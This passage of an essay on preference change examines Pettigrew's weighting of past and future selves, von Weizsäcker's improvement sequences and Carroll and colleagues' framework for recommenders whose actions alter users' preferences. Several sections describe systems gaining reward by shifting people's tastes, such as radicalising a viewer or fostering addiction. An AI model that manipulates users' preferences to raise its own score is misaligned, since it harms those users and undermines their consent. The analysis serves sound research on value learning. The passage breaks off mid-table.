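This distinction helps in interpreting the woman's 6. If she means that a day in the workshop would be worth 6 to her as she is now, she may be happy to let her later self judge the later years. If she means that she does not want to become someone who spends her life there, she has a view about those years, and an average that ignored it would be incomplete. A value learner that recorded only the number could not tell which she meant, but it could ask her.

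### Local and global utilities

Pettigrew also gives weight to the earlier self. He calls the value that a self at one time puts on an outcome its local utility. He argues that a person chooses on behalf of all the selves that make up her life, so she should decide using her global utilities, which are weighted averages of those selves' local utilities.

Choosing for both selves is like choosing for a club whose members disagree. The person deciding should consider the other members' wishes along with her own. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) explains that the present self holds the power to decide only temporarily, having received it from the previous self, and will soon pass it to the next.

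Suppose the man in Unhappy Parent gives his present self three times as much weight as his later self. His global utility for adopting is then

(3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99.

If he stays child-free, his values do not change, so that life scores 120 whatever the weights are. Under Pettigrew's revised test, a nudge must serve the person's global utilities both before and after it, and this nudge fails. The result does not depend much on the weights, since adopting would score higher only if the present self had more than 93% of the total weight. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the nudge in Happy Parent passes the revised test.

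Pettigrew puts some limits on the weights. We normally owe each of our selves at least some weight, and we may owe more to a self whom the decision will particularly affect, or to a past self whose sacrifices we now benefit from. We owe nothing to a self whose values we find morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks it wrong to eat meat can ignore the wishes of his meat-eating past self. Within these limits, we may give more weight to the selves we identify with, or spread the weight as equally as we can.

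### The woman's threshold

Let *w* be the weight on the woman's earlier self. Home scores 10 at any weight, since she would keep her present values if she stayed. The workshop scores

6*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 6*w*,

which exceeds 10 only if *w* is less than a third. If her two selves counted equally, the workshop would score 9 and she would stay at home. Her later self prefers the workshop by 8 and her earlier self prefers home by only 4, so one might have expected an equal vote to favour the workshop. It doesn't, because the later self has no vote on what staying at home is worth.

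*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives a similar example with a more lenient threshold. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which she values at 5, and the police, which she values at 3 but would value at 10 after joining. Leaving her past selves aside, if *w* is the weight she gives her present self, she should join if 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) exceeds 5, so *w* must be below 5/7. She can give her present self most of the weight and still choose the police, because the change would bring her a larger gain.

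If every year of a life gets equal weight, the right choice depends on how long the woman has already done piecework. Count one self for each year, and suppose that she has twenty working years left and would come to like the workshop at once. If she has done piecework for ten years, *w* is 10/30 and the two jobs tie. She should move to the workshop if she has done piecework for only five years, but stay if she has done it for fifteen. There may be some reason to disturb older people less, but it is strange that the number of years she has already worked should determine where she spends the next twenty.

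### Selves who may never exist

Under Pettigrew's method, only the selves who exist in an outcome help determine its value. If the system leaves the woman at home, the workshop self, who rates piecework at 4, never exists, so her rating doesn't count. If we let her judge both jobs, home would score 10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and the workshop would win at any *w* below two-thirds. That rule would double the threshold because of a dissatisfaction that nobody would feel if the woman stayed at home.

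Bykvist gives a good reason to leave such selves out. Someone might rate two lives at −20 each if she led the first, and at 20 each if she led the second. If both selves' ratings of both lives count equally, the lives tie at zero, although she would hate leading the first and love leading the second.

Even so, Pettigrew's method has trouble comparing lives with different numbers of selves. He assumes that the weights within each life add up to one, and admits in *Nudging for changing selves* that this may be implausible when one life is longer. Suppose all of a patient's selves would value her life at 12 without a treatment, and the treatment would add another self who valued it at 8. If the others still valued it at 12, the treatment would lower the average, which would count against it. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, has a similar problem with adding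 people whose lives are good but below average.

### Who sets the weights?

The weights settle the woman's case, so their source matters. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that under the theory, rationality requires only that the weights sum to one. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, and can reasonably give most weight to his present self because he is more closely connected to it in memory and values than to his retired self.

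Burri then reverses the case, so that Fernanda wants the portraits now and will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. It seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory could accommodate that too, so Burri doubts that it offers much practical guidance, but also thinks that no work in decision theory can do much better.

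A person who decides for herself can accept this looseness because she chooses the weights. A job-matching system has to get them from somewhere. If its designer sets *w*, he chooses between the woman's selves, since she goes to the workshop if he sets it at 0.3 and stays at home if he sets it at 0.4.

Pettigrew thinks an outsider can sometimes discover the weights a person already uses from what she and others say and choose. If people tend to discount future selves they don't identify with, and the woman says she doesn't recognise herself in the person the workshop would make her, that is evidence she gives that person little weight.

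Choices alone are weaker evidence, because they do not separate the weight she puts on her later self from what she expects that self to feel. The workshop scores 9 if *w* is a half and she expects to rate it at 12, and also if *w* is three-quarters and she expects to rate it at 18, so she turns down the job either way.

Many people have never decided how much their retired selves should count, and fewer still will have decided how much to weigh a self who likes workshops, so there will often be no weights to discover. Pettigrew would allow a nudge if there were strong evidence that the person would have set weights that favoured it, had she considered the matter. Such evidence would mostly be statistical. Pettigrew argues that using it need not treat people as though their traits determined their ends, because we can predict that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain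 without denying that she is free. That seems right about freedom, but predicting a person's weights this way assumes that people like her have considered the question and agree.

A further difficulty is that the woman's weights may change when she does. Suppose that each of her selves gives three-quarters of the weight to herself. The workshop then scores 7.5 before the placement and 10.5 after it, against 10 for home. Her selves' disagreement about jobs has become a disagreement about weights. Pettigrew says that a person choosing for others has to consider their values but not the weights they would use in her place. The woman can follow that rule when she chooses today, but a third party applying the revised test still needs her approval at both times. The earlier self's veto therefore returns whenever that self gives herself a third of the weight or more.

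### One scale for two selves

All these thresholds assume a common scale, which standard utility theory doesn't provide. If the woman's first row were doubled, the workshop would score 12 at every weight and could never beat home at 20. Pettigrew compares averaging utilities on different scales to finding the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

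Pettigrew examines several ways to match the selves' utility scales. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one judge could imagine being different people and rank, for example, being Ben with one outcome against being Camille with another. The judge's own utilities for these combinations would be on a single scale. To use this method, the woman would have to imagine being her workshop self well enough to make such comparisons. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this when their values change most, and Paul's work on transformative experience gives reasons to think they can't.

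The zero-one rule gives each person's worst outcome 0 and her best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects to it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible ways for life to go. Each new worst outcome is assigned 0, which raises the utility of other outcomes, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises although nothing has happened to him. The rule would also determine the result in the woman's case in advance. If the two jobs were the only outcomes, home would be worth 1 to her and the workshop 0 before a placement, and the reverse after it. The workshop would then score 1 − *w* and home 1, so home would be the better option for any *w* above zero.

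Another suggestion is to match the two selves' utilities at two outcomes whose value has not changed. Police training probably doesn't change how much Aneri likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream. But the outcomes that need matching are whole lives, which include how much conformity her job demands. After training, she will value any life that involves conformity more than she used to, regardless of which ice cream it includes.

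Pettigrew thinks that a related method, matching intervals, can succeed. *How much more* Aneri likes chocolate than vanilla, all else equal, might stay the same even if the values of whole lives shift. This would fix the size of the later self's unit but not her zero point, which also matters. If we add 5 to both numbers in the woman's second row, all the gaps stay the same, but the workshop wins at any *w* below 7/11 instead of 1/3. Bykvist's zero, the point at which she neither likes nor dislikes her life, could serve as the zero point, provided both selves can find it.

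The level of detail in which outcomes are described can also reverse the answer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew considers adopting a girl, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As evidence comes in over the years, he comes to prefer whichever he then thinks more likely. If the calculation treats adopting Sophie as a single outcome, adopting her scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. If it separates life with an introverted Sophie from life with an extroverted one, and weights his selves equally, adopting her scores 0.

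Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of a person's selves would care about. This is very hard for a job-matching system. Its category "workshop" might leave out the noise, the supervisor or the friends at the next bench, and the system may not learn which of these matter to the later self until that self exists.

### Could a system win by creating intense preferences?

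Once the scales match, strength of feeling can substitute for weight. Bring back the sect's farm, which the woman rates at 1 today and would come to rate at 15:

| Weight on the earlier self | Home | Workshop | Sect's farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 10 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

The workshop never comes first, because any weighting that puts it above home puts the farm higher still. Giving the earlier self more weight rules out this farm, but even if she had nine-tenths of the weight, a sect whose teaching could raise her later rating above 91 would win. A system that could influence how strongly people come to feel would therefore have an incentive to look for the experiences that produce the most ardent converts.

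Pettigrew makes an exception for abhorrent selves. If the woman finds the sect's values morally abhorrent, she can give her converted self no weight, and the farm's score drops to 1. The exception would not help her if she merely found the sect's life narrow or silly. One could also discount preferences that come from manipulation, as Bykvist does by considering only those that are rational, autonomous and authentic. But then we would need a test of manipulation before averaging, and that test, more than the averaging, would exclude the farm.

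### How people weigh their own selves

Economists have modelled how people might actually make this trade-off. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how they weigh their current worldview against the one they expect to have. At the core of the model, a person with worldview α picks a new one, α′, to maximise

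(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)).

Here z(α′) is what she would do under the new worldview. The first U is how good that action would seem to her then, and the second is how good it seems to her now. The weight on her current worldview is λ, so a more flexible person has a lower λ.

With the woman's numbers, keeping her worldview and doing piecework gives 10, and adopting the workshop worldview gives 12(1 − λ) + 6λ. She adopts the workshop worldview if λ is below a third. This is Pettigrew's calculation with λ in place of *w*.

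Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person will keep her worldview if λ is high enough and no other worldview would make her favourite action seem as good. The woman meets the second condition, since piecework is worth 10 under her present worldview and only 4 under the workshop one.

The result is different when every action seems better under one worldview than under another. Suppose the new outlook would raise the woman's rating of piecework to 11 and of the workshop to 20, and λ is 0.8. Switching straight to the workshop scores 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8, so she refuses. But she could adopt a slightly rosier outlook, under which she would still do piecework and would rate it at 10.1. That scores 10.02, which beats the 10 she gets by keeping her current outlook. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in such cases people drift step by step to the happier worldview for any λ below one. In the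 model people foresee where the steps lead, but they discount the future, so an unwelcome change of job counts for little when it is many steps away.

If the theory is right, a system could in principle estimate a person's λ and use it in place of *w*. But knowing how people weigh their selves does not tell us how they should. A pension adviser who knew exactly how little a client cared about her old age would still have to decide whether to follow that preference.

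The people in the model also choose their own worldviews. A woman with a low λ might easily talk herself into liking the workshop, but she has not agreed to let a job-matching system do it for her. If the system used each person's λ to decide whom to place, it would make the biggest changes to the people who change most easily. And if it estimated her λ from how easily she had adapted to earlier jobs, the estimate would partly reflect which jobs the system had given her.

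## Can economists call a change an improvement when it alters the standard of judgement?

Averaging the woman's two selves requires choosing weights and putting both selves on one scale, and most economists would rather do neither. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they want, which works only if the policy does not change what they want.

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares judging an economy by preferences it has shaped to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this problem explains why economists such as Stigler and Becker kept assuming for so long that tastes are fixed. They wanted to judge an economy by its citizens' own preferences, a commitment he calls normative individualism, and saw no way to do so if the economy was shaping those preferences.

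Preferences are endogenous when they depend on the institutions, goods or choices they are used to evaluate. Herbert Gintis raised the problem for education in 1974. A school helps form what its pupils will want as adults, so their later satisfaction is not an independent test of the school. Robert Pollak discussed endogenous tastes and welfare more generally in 1978. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change?* (2024), still calls preference change a "blind spot" for economics.

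Sunstein extended the problem to legal rules in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (1993). A government cannot measure how much people value a marsh before deciding who has rights over it, because somebody already has those rights, and having them affects the valuation. In a 1974 study by Judd Hammack and Gardner Brown, duck hunters would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a habitat but would demand $1,044 to accept it. Part of that gap may reflect the hunters' limited incomes, since people can demand more than they could afford to pay. But a regulator who wants to respect existing preferences still has to choose between the two figures, and the law has already influenced both, so Sunstein concludes that there is no neutral starting point.

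Laws may also affect preferences years later. In *Endogenous Green Preferences*, Vora and Zappala used surveys from 38 countries to compare people of different ages within the same country and year. Those who had lived under stricter environmental policies in early adulthood were more supportive of such policies later in life. A law that voters initially oppose may therefore help build support for itself over time. However, the events that led to the law may also have influenced people who were young at the time.

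### Changing tastes one step at a time

Von Weizsäcker tries to keep normative individualism without assuming that tastes are fixed. As he recounts in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), in 1971 he proved a result for an economy with two goods, but many theorists doubted it would hold for more, and nobody followed it up. He later extended it himself.

He starts from someone who consumes the same bundle of goods for so long that her tastes settle. Write ρ(x) for the tastes that bundle x produces in this way. His central assumption is:

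If she prefers y to x with tastes ρ(x), she also prefers y to x with tastes ρ(y).

On this assumption, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive. "Status-quo-favouring" is a clearer name, because philosophers use "adaptive" for preferences adapted to deprivation. Fixed tastes are the special case in which ρ(x) and ρ(y) are the same.

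The woman satisfies the condition, since she prefers piecework while doing piecework and the workshop while working there. An economist can then say little except that she should stay wherever she is. Von Weizsäcker therefore asks whether she could get from one job to the other in smaller steps, each of which she would prefer given her tastes at the time. He calls such a series an improvement sequence. If one leads from piecework to the workshop and none leads back, the workshop is in one sense better.

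Suppose her jobs differ only in how much company and how much quiet they offer. In a special case of von Weizsäcker's own two-good example, someone whose tastes have settled on her present job will accept a new one if

(old company ÷ new company) + (old quiet ÷ new quiet) < 2.

| | Company | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Piecework at home | 1 | 6 |
| Mornings at the workshop | 4 | 4 |
| Full days at the workshop | 8 | 3 |

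If the system offers her full days straight away, the sum is 1/8 + 6/3, or about 2.13, and she refuses. If it offers her mornings, the sum is 1/4 + 6/4 = 1.75, and she accepts. Once she is used to mornings, the sum for full days is 4/8 + 4/3, or about 1.83, so she accepts those too. She would refuse every move back.

The intermediate job changes how she judges the next one. While she works alone, she values the extra company of full days less than the quiet she would lose. After some time on mornings, she values company more and quiet less.

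None of this shows that she has reason to go through the whole sequence, so von Weizsäcker introduces his improvement axiom. It says that people who can choose between an improvement sequence and staying where they start prefer the sequence, even though they know their tastes will change on the way. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is the only part of his theory that makes an evaluative comparison across different tastes. He refuses to assume instead that people have fixed preferences about which preferences to have, because that would bring back fixed tastes at a higher level.

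### Why the steps do not lead in a circle

An improvement sequence would be hard to call progress if it could end where it began. Theorem 1 rules this out, under certain conditions, for someone whose preferences favour the status quo.

In the example with company and quiet, the proof is short. Under the rule for accepting a job, the average of the two ratios must be below 1. The square root of their product is never larger than their average, so their product must also be below 1, and company multiplied by quiet is therefore greater in the new job than in the old one. This figure is 6 at home, 16 on mornings and 24 on full days. Because it rises with every accepted job, it cannot return to its starting value.

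Von Weizsäcker has a similar shortcut for the general case. It assumes that utilities under different tastes share one scale, and that people get the most utility from any bundle when they have the tastes it produces. Each step then immediately raises a person's utility, and getting used to the new bundle cannot lower her utility.

The full theorem doesn't require the shared scale, but it needs other assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a strict preference survives very small changes in the goods or in the person's tastes. More of everything must always be better. If two sets of tastes have different indifference curves through the same bundle, those curves must not meet anywhere else. When there are more than two goods, he also assumes that for any two-step improvement there is another route between the same endpoints whose middle bundle is a mixture of the two. In these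 versions of the theorem, tastes adjust fully after each step. For tastes that adjust gradually, his 2013 draft assumes in effect that a person's well-being never falls while she gets used to an unchanged bundle.

Status-quo-favouring preferences are not enough without some such conditions. Von Weizsäcker gives a counterexample with three bundles, which could be three jobs:

| Present job | First choice | Second | Third |
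|---|---|---|---|
| Piecework | Workshop | Piecework | Office |
| Workshop | Office | Workshop | Piecework |
| Office | Piecework | Office | Workshop |

She would endorse each move after making it. For example, she prefers the workshop to piecework both before and after she goes there. But her moves form a circle, from piecework to the workshop, then to the office, and back to piecework. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns goods that people can have in any quantity. A job-matching system usually chooses from a list of whole jobs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will avoid such circles.

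People who seek novelty can keep switching back and forth between just two options. Suppose a film viewer always rates the genre she has watched for the past month at 6 and the other genre at 8. She will switch from thrillers to comedies, and a month later back to thrillers. Even if she loses 1 point with each switch, she will still switch, because the new genre is worth 7 to her after the loss and the current one is worth 6. After twelve switches she is watching thrillers again and has lost 12 points. A recommender that counted each accepted suggestion as an improvement would have recorded twelve improvements. Von Weizsäcker calls these preferences anti-adaptive. Bykvist's example of someone who would regret either marrying or staying single has the same structure.

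An ordinary liking for variety is less of a problem. People who have eaten meat for several days may want fish, and people stop being hungry after a meal. Von Weizsäcker replies that we should measure consumption over periods long enough to include the whole cycle. This makes sense for meals, but the viewer's films also look stable if we count them by the year. The length of the period can therefore determine whether there is a circle to explain.

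### A ranking that ignores the past

Theorem 2 starts from the absence of circles. It also assumes continuity, that more is better, and that what someone eventually buys at given prices and income does not depend on the tastes she started with. Von Weizsäcker proves that there is then a function V, which never changes, such that

V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y.

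In the example, company multiplied by quiet can serve as V. V looks like the fixed utility function of traditional economics, but it describes which bundles a person could reach by improvements, and her preferences at a given moment may rank bundles differently. The proof shows that her long-run choices contain no cycles, then uses a standard theorem to construct a utility function that fits them.

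It also follows that her preferences must favour the status quo. If she wanted to move from x to y and then back, the sequence x, y, x would be a circle. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) summarises the two theorems by saying that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive in his sense.

An observer could in principle learn V from behaviour, but would have to wait for people's tastes to adjust. In the same two-good example, suppose one good doubles in price relative to the other. At first, the consumer buys 29% less of it relative to the other good. Once her tastes have adapted to the new mixture, the reduction reaches 50%. A value learner that relied on her first response would underestimate how much her purchases would eventually change.

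If V exists, it resolves Sunstein's worry about starting points, because the ranking is the same wherever a person begins. But the assumption about long-run choices rules out the cases where that worry is most serious. If piecework and full days at the workshop are the only jobs available, the woman stays in whichever she has. Her long-run choice then depends on her history, so Theorem 2 does not apply to her. Adding the mornings would bring her to full days from any starting point.

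Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that long-run choices can depend on initial preferences. When they do, he says, consumers are very likely to settle on a choice that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists further away. He leaves most of the resulting welfare questions for later work.

### Offering the woman a bonus

In the running example, the woman at home rates piecework at 10 and the workshop at 6, so she refuses a direct move. If the system offers a bonus worth 5 to her, the workshop is worth 11 and she accepts. Any bonus worth more than 4 would be enough.

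At the workshop, she comes to rate the job itself at 12 and piecework at 4. If the bonus is still worth 5 to her, the job and bonus together are worth 17, and she would return home only for a payment worth more than 13. She could therefore get home through a series of improvements, but she would be much better paid there than when she left. Von Weizsäcker proves a similar result for someone whose circumstances alternate between rain and sunshine. If every change is an improvement, that person must have a larger budget when the rain returns than when it last rained.

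Under the theory, the workshop with the bonus is therefore better than piecework, whether or not her later 12 is more than her earlier 10. The theory doesn't rank the workshop alone against piecework, because she would refuse to go there from home and would refuse to leave once she was used to it. The same is true with any bonus worth up to 4. Smaller steps might settle the comparison, as they did in the example with company and quiet, but only if there are suitable jobs in between.

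If the bonus is temporary and stops after three months, the value of the workshop job to her falls from 17 to 12. She still prefers it to piecework, which is now worth only 4 to her, but she would not choose to lose the bonus, so this is not an improvement sequence. The system would have used the bonus to change her tastes, then relied on her new tastes to keep her there for less. To make the arrangement an improvement, the employer would have to continue the bonus or replace it with something she values at least as much.

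Chen and Yang's quiz prizes were temporary too, and many students kept reading foreign news after the prizes ended. Ending the prizes seems less troubling if they helped students discover what the news was worth to them than if they created a habit. Von Weizsäcker's test does not distinguish these cases, because it uses only the preferences the students had at each step.

### Products that most people reject in advance

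Some changes cannot be reached through a series of steps that everyone would accept. Von Weizsäcker describes "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would have rejected beforehand. Once such a product exists, people's tastes change, and they show by buying it that they now consider it an improvement. The smartphone is a plausible example.

He uses these entrepreneurs to argue for markets. If people favour whatever they already have, a majority will tend to vote to keep things as they are, and a society that decided everything by vote would stagnate. An entrepreneur can begin with a few willing customers, without the majority's permission.

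This argument works best for people who remain free to refuse the product. A customer who buys a smartphone after seeing her friends use one has agreed to the change, based on the tastes she had when she bought it. Someone who buys one only because her bank and her employer require it has not agreed. If she later becomes fond of it, her approval has the same weakness as the contented parent's, because the change produced that approval.

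Von Weizsäcker uses potatoes as an example of habit formation. The Prussian kings worked hard to persuade or force their subjects to eat them, and the subjects later preferred potatoes to other staple foods. We cannot use later approval to distinguish the king from the entrepreneur, since people end up satisfied in both cases. A job-matching system that advertises the workshop and accepts a refusal resembles the entrepreneur, while one that places the woman there without asking is closer to the king.

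### Improvements that end in addiction

A person can also agree to every step and end up worse off. Suppose a non-smoker rates an evening with friends at 10, and an evening with friends and a cigarette at 10.5. Once she smokes regularly, she rates such evenings at 7 with cigarettes and 3 without. She chose to start and does not want to stop, so her preferences favour the status quo and her choices never lead her back to where she started. But if her earlier and later ratings are on the same scale, she now enjoys her evenings less than she did as a non-smoker.

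Christoph Vanberg's *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), a comment on von Weizsäcker's theory, raises this problem for the improvement axiom. Vanberg finds it plausible that people would agree to a series of steps through which they learn to enjoy playing the piano. But von Weizsäcker's assumption about changing tastes also fits alcohol and tobacco, where the axiom seems much less plausible because someone who foresaw the whole sequence might well refuse the first cigarette.

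Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent is a similar case. The man prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so adopting is an improvement sequence with a single step. His rating of his life falls from 120 to 12, but the theory cannot account for this because it compares outcomes only under the same tastes. Von Weizsäcker's shortcut proof excludes both this man and the smoker, since it assumes that adapting to a new situation never reduces utility. But checking that assumption requires measuring the utility of their earlier and later selves on a common scale, and the full theorem was meant to avoid the need for one.

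Under von Weizsäcker's definition, it would also be an improvement to lead the woman to the sect's farm in small steps, each of which she preferred at the time. Checking that such steps never form a circle is a useful test of consistency, but it does not show that the farm is good for her.

Von Weizsäcker claims that people by and large behave as the improvement axiom says, so a few addicts would not refute the claim. He also has evidence for the assumption about tastes, since studies of consumer demand have long found that people who consumed more of something in the past tend to want more of it later. In his 2024 book, he argues that the many experimental findings against fixed preferences are consistent with his hypothesis.

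Christoph Vanberg agrees that the hypothesis captures an important part of human psychology, but he is less convinced by von Weizsäcker's indirect proof of it. Von Weizsäcker argues that people with novelty-seeking tastes would behave unpredictably, whereas real people and institutions are fairly stable. Vanberg points out that much behaviour is unpredictable and that institutions keep changing. Other theories could also explain whatever stability there is, such as one in which people repeat actions that have brought them rewards.

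### May someone else skip the steps?

Christoph Vanberg's other main objection is that V could be used to justify coercion. In the example with company and quiet, V ranks full days at the workshop above piecework, although the woman would refuse to move there directly. A policymaker could conclude that she was mistaken about her interests and impose the move, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. She would end up in the same job as if she had taken the steps herself.

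He argues that this conclusion needs an additional premise. The improvement axiom means that she prefers the whole sequence to staying at home. It does not mean that full days are better than piecework when the two jobs are considered by themselves, and at the outset she would deny that they are. V indicates that there is a route she could agree to, but if the system takes her directly to the end of that route, she has not agreed to anything.

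The economist Viktor Vanberg distinguishes two kinds of normative individualism: "utility individualism", the view that an arrangement should be judged by how well it serves people's interests, and "choice individualism", the view that people must make the choice themselves. On the second view, the woman can choose only with the preferences she has now. Others may tell her how those preferences are likely to change, but they may not act on her future preferences in her place.

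Von Weizsäcker's own account of freedom suggests the second view, since he holds that a choice is legitimate simply because the person made it. Christoph Vanberg points out that someone who believes this doesn't need a single correct ranking of the alternatives. Such a person can defend freedom of choice regardless of whether people's preferences favour the status quo.

Choice individualism would stop a system from placing the woman against her will, but it gives less guidance on how the system may present the offer. Presentation can matter even for grave decisions, as Scott Halpern and colleagues showed in 2013 when they gave seriously ill patients forms for recording what care they wanted near the end of life. 77% of patients chose comfort care when the form had it selected in advance, but only 43% did when the form had life extension selected. After the researchers explained that they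 had assigned the forms at random and invited the patients to reconsider, only two of the 132 changed their choices. The others may have had no settled preference, or they may have come to endorse the choice they had made. In either case, accurate information did not remove the form's influence.

Von Weizsäcker has proposed that citizens' preferences can still serve as a standard if several influences compete to shape them. A service that was the woman's only source of job offers would fail this test. But competition may not be enough, because people facing a very long list of jobs may take whichever appears first.

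Fabian and Dold (2025) put more weight on how the person forms her preferences. They describe a learning process that leads to "agentic" preferences, which are stable, reasonable, autonomous and connected with well-being. They argue that such preferences could serve as a standard for judging nudges. Under this standard, the woman's ranking would have more authority if she had tried both jobs and thought about how each was changing her. The standard would also let a designer discount her ranking as unreasonable.

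*Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026) argues that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, and that theorists should state which values they rely on. The job-matching system would have to state its values even if it knew V perfectly, because it could use V either to justify placing the woman at the workshop or to find an intermediate job to offer her and then accept her refusal.

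## Whose preferences do current learning methods serve?

Designers rarely say whether their system should serve a user's earlier or later preferences, but the way they collect and use feedback usually decides it. For example, a recommender that learns from tonight's clicks serves the user's current preferences, while an assistant that still relies on last year's profile serves older ones. Carroll and colleagues developed the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, a framework for comparing such choices.

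### From one reward function to several

The framework extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. The ordinary version has four parts:

- S, the states the world can be in
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- R(s, a, s′), a number for how good that step is

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over its horizon of H steps. For the job-matching system, a step could be a month and R could be the woman's rating of that month. But the model allows only one R, and she has two sets of ratings.

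Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the person's state of mind and give each θ its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. In the woman's case, θ has two values, one for each row of her table, and a placement moves her from the first to the second. Each R_θ can evaluate any step, including steps she would experience in the other state of mind, and her rating of 6 for the workshop is an example.

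One could avoid the added complexity by treating θ as part of the state of the world and keeping a single reward function, but someone would still have to decide which self's rating to enter for each month. The obvious choice is the self who lives through that month, but other choices are possible.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward under R_θ alone. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The woman's case is ambiguous because her first row favours home every month and her second favours the workshop every month.

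In practice, R_θ is whatever ratings a learning method would recover from the person at that moment, so θ can include beliefs and moods as well as tastes. If the method can't tell these apart, it assigns a new reward function both to a woman who has just found out what the workshop pays and to a woman whose tastes have changed. The framework therefore does not distinguish preference discovery from preference change.

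### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the framework's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original tastes. He rates each step as follows:

| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Changed Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the rewards as Bob feels them at the time. If it shows him the content at every step for H steps, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total is 100(H − 2). Doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, with 20 against 0. Exposure scores higher over three steps, with 100 against 30, and over ten steps, with 800 against 100. Original Bob would score those ten steps of exposure at −1,000, because he objects even to the ones he would come to enjoy.

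Even if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, rating the first exposure far below −100 might not prevent it. Carroll and colleagues argue that changed Bob could then inflate his ratings too, and each could keep exaggerating to outweigh the other indefinitely. Original Bob would also need to know how many steps the system was planning for to choose a large enough number.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the numbers can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. A designer has to add something else, such as a view about which changes are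 good for people.

### Influence and the length of the horizon

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with the inaction policy, which always does nothing. They call the probabilities of θ over time under this policy the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces different probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

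The definition covers side effects as well as changes that raise the system's score, and it applies whether the influence is good or bad. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, for at least two months. Those conversations would count as influence under the definition, just as the videos that converted Bob do.

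Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about long horizons. It covers cases with finitely many states, no randomness, and two states of mind, where the person can move from the first to the second but not back. Let r̄(before) be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without changing her, by her original tastes. Let r̄(after) be the average that some policy earns once she has changed, by her new tastes. If

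r̄(after) − r̄(before) > ε

for some positive ε, then a system that adds up rewards as she feels them has an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. The cost of changing her is paid once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

The woman's case fits these conditions if she can't change back. The workshop earns 6 instead of 10 in the first month, a loss of 4, and 12 instead of 10 in every later month, a gain of 2. The two policies' totals are equal after three months, and from the fourth month on, placing her gives the system a higher total. Like any sum across her two selves, these totals assume that her preferences before and after the change can be measured on a common scale.

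Keeping horizons short, as the theorem might suggest, does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait attracts clicks today but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that plans one step ahead will show it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it, which Carroll and colleagues note was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also let a system find slower strategies, such as building up an addiction.

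A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers intended. Suppose a recommender always picks the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Its developers deploy it, retrain it on the results and repeat. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this procedure converges on the best long-term policy, even though the system chooses only one video at a time.

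### Eight ways to choose the judge

When a case is ambiguous, somebody has to decide whose ratings count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last one in this table is their "ParetoUD", where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable":

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Methods that resemble it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self living through it | Recommenders trained on clicks over long horizons | Rewards moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
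| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Human-feedback training, if people judge after reading | Ignores all earlier objections |
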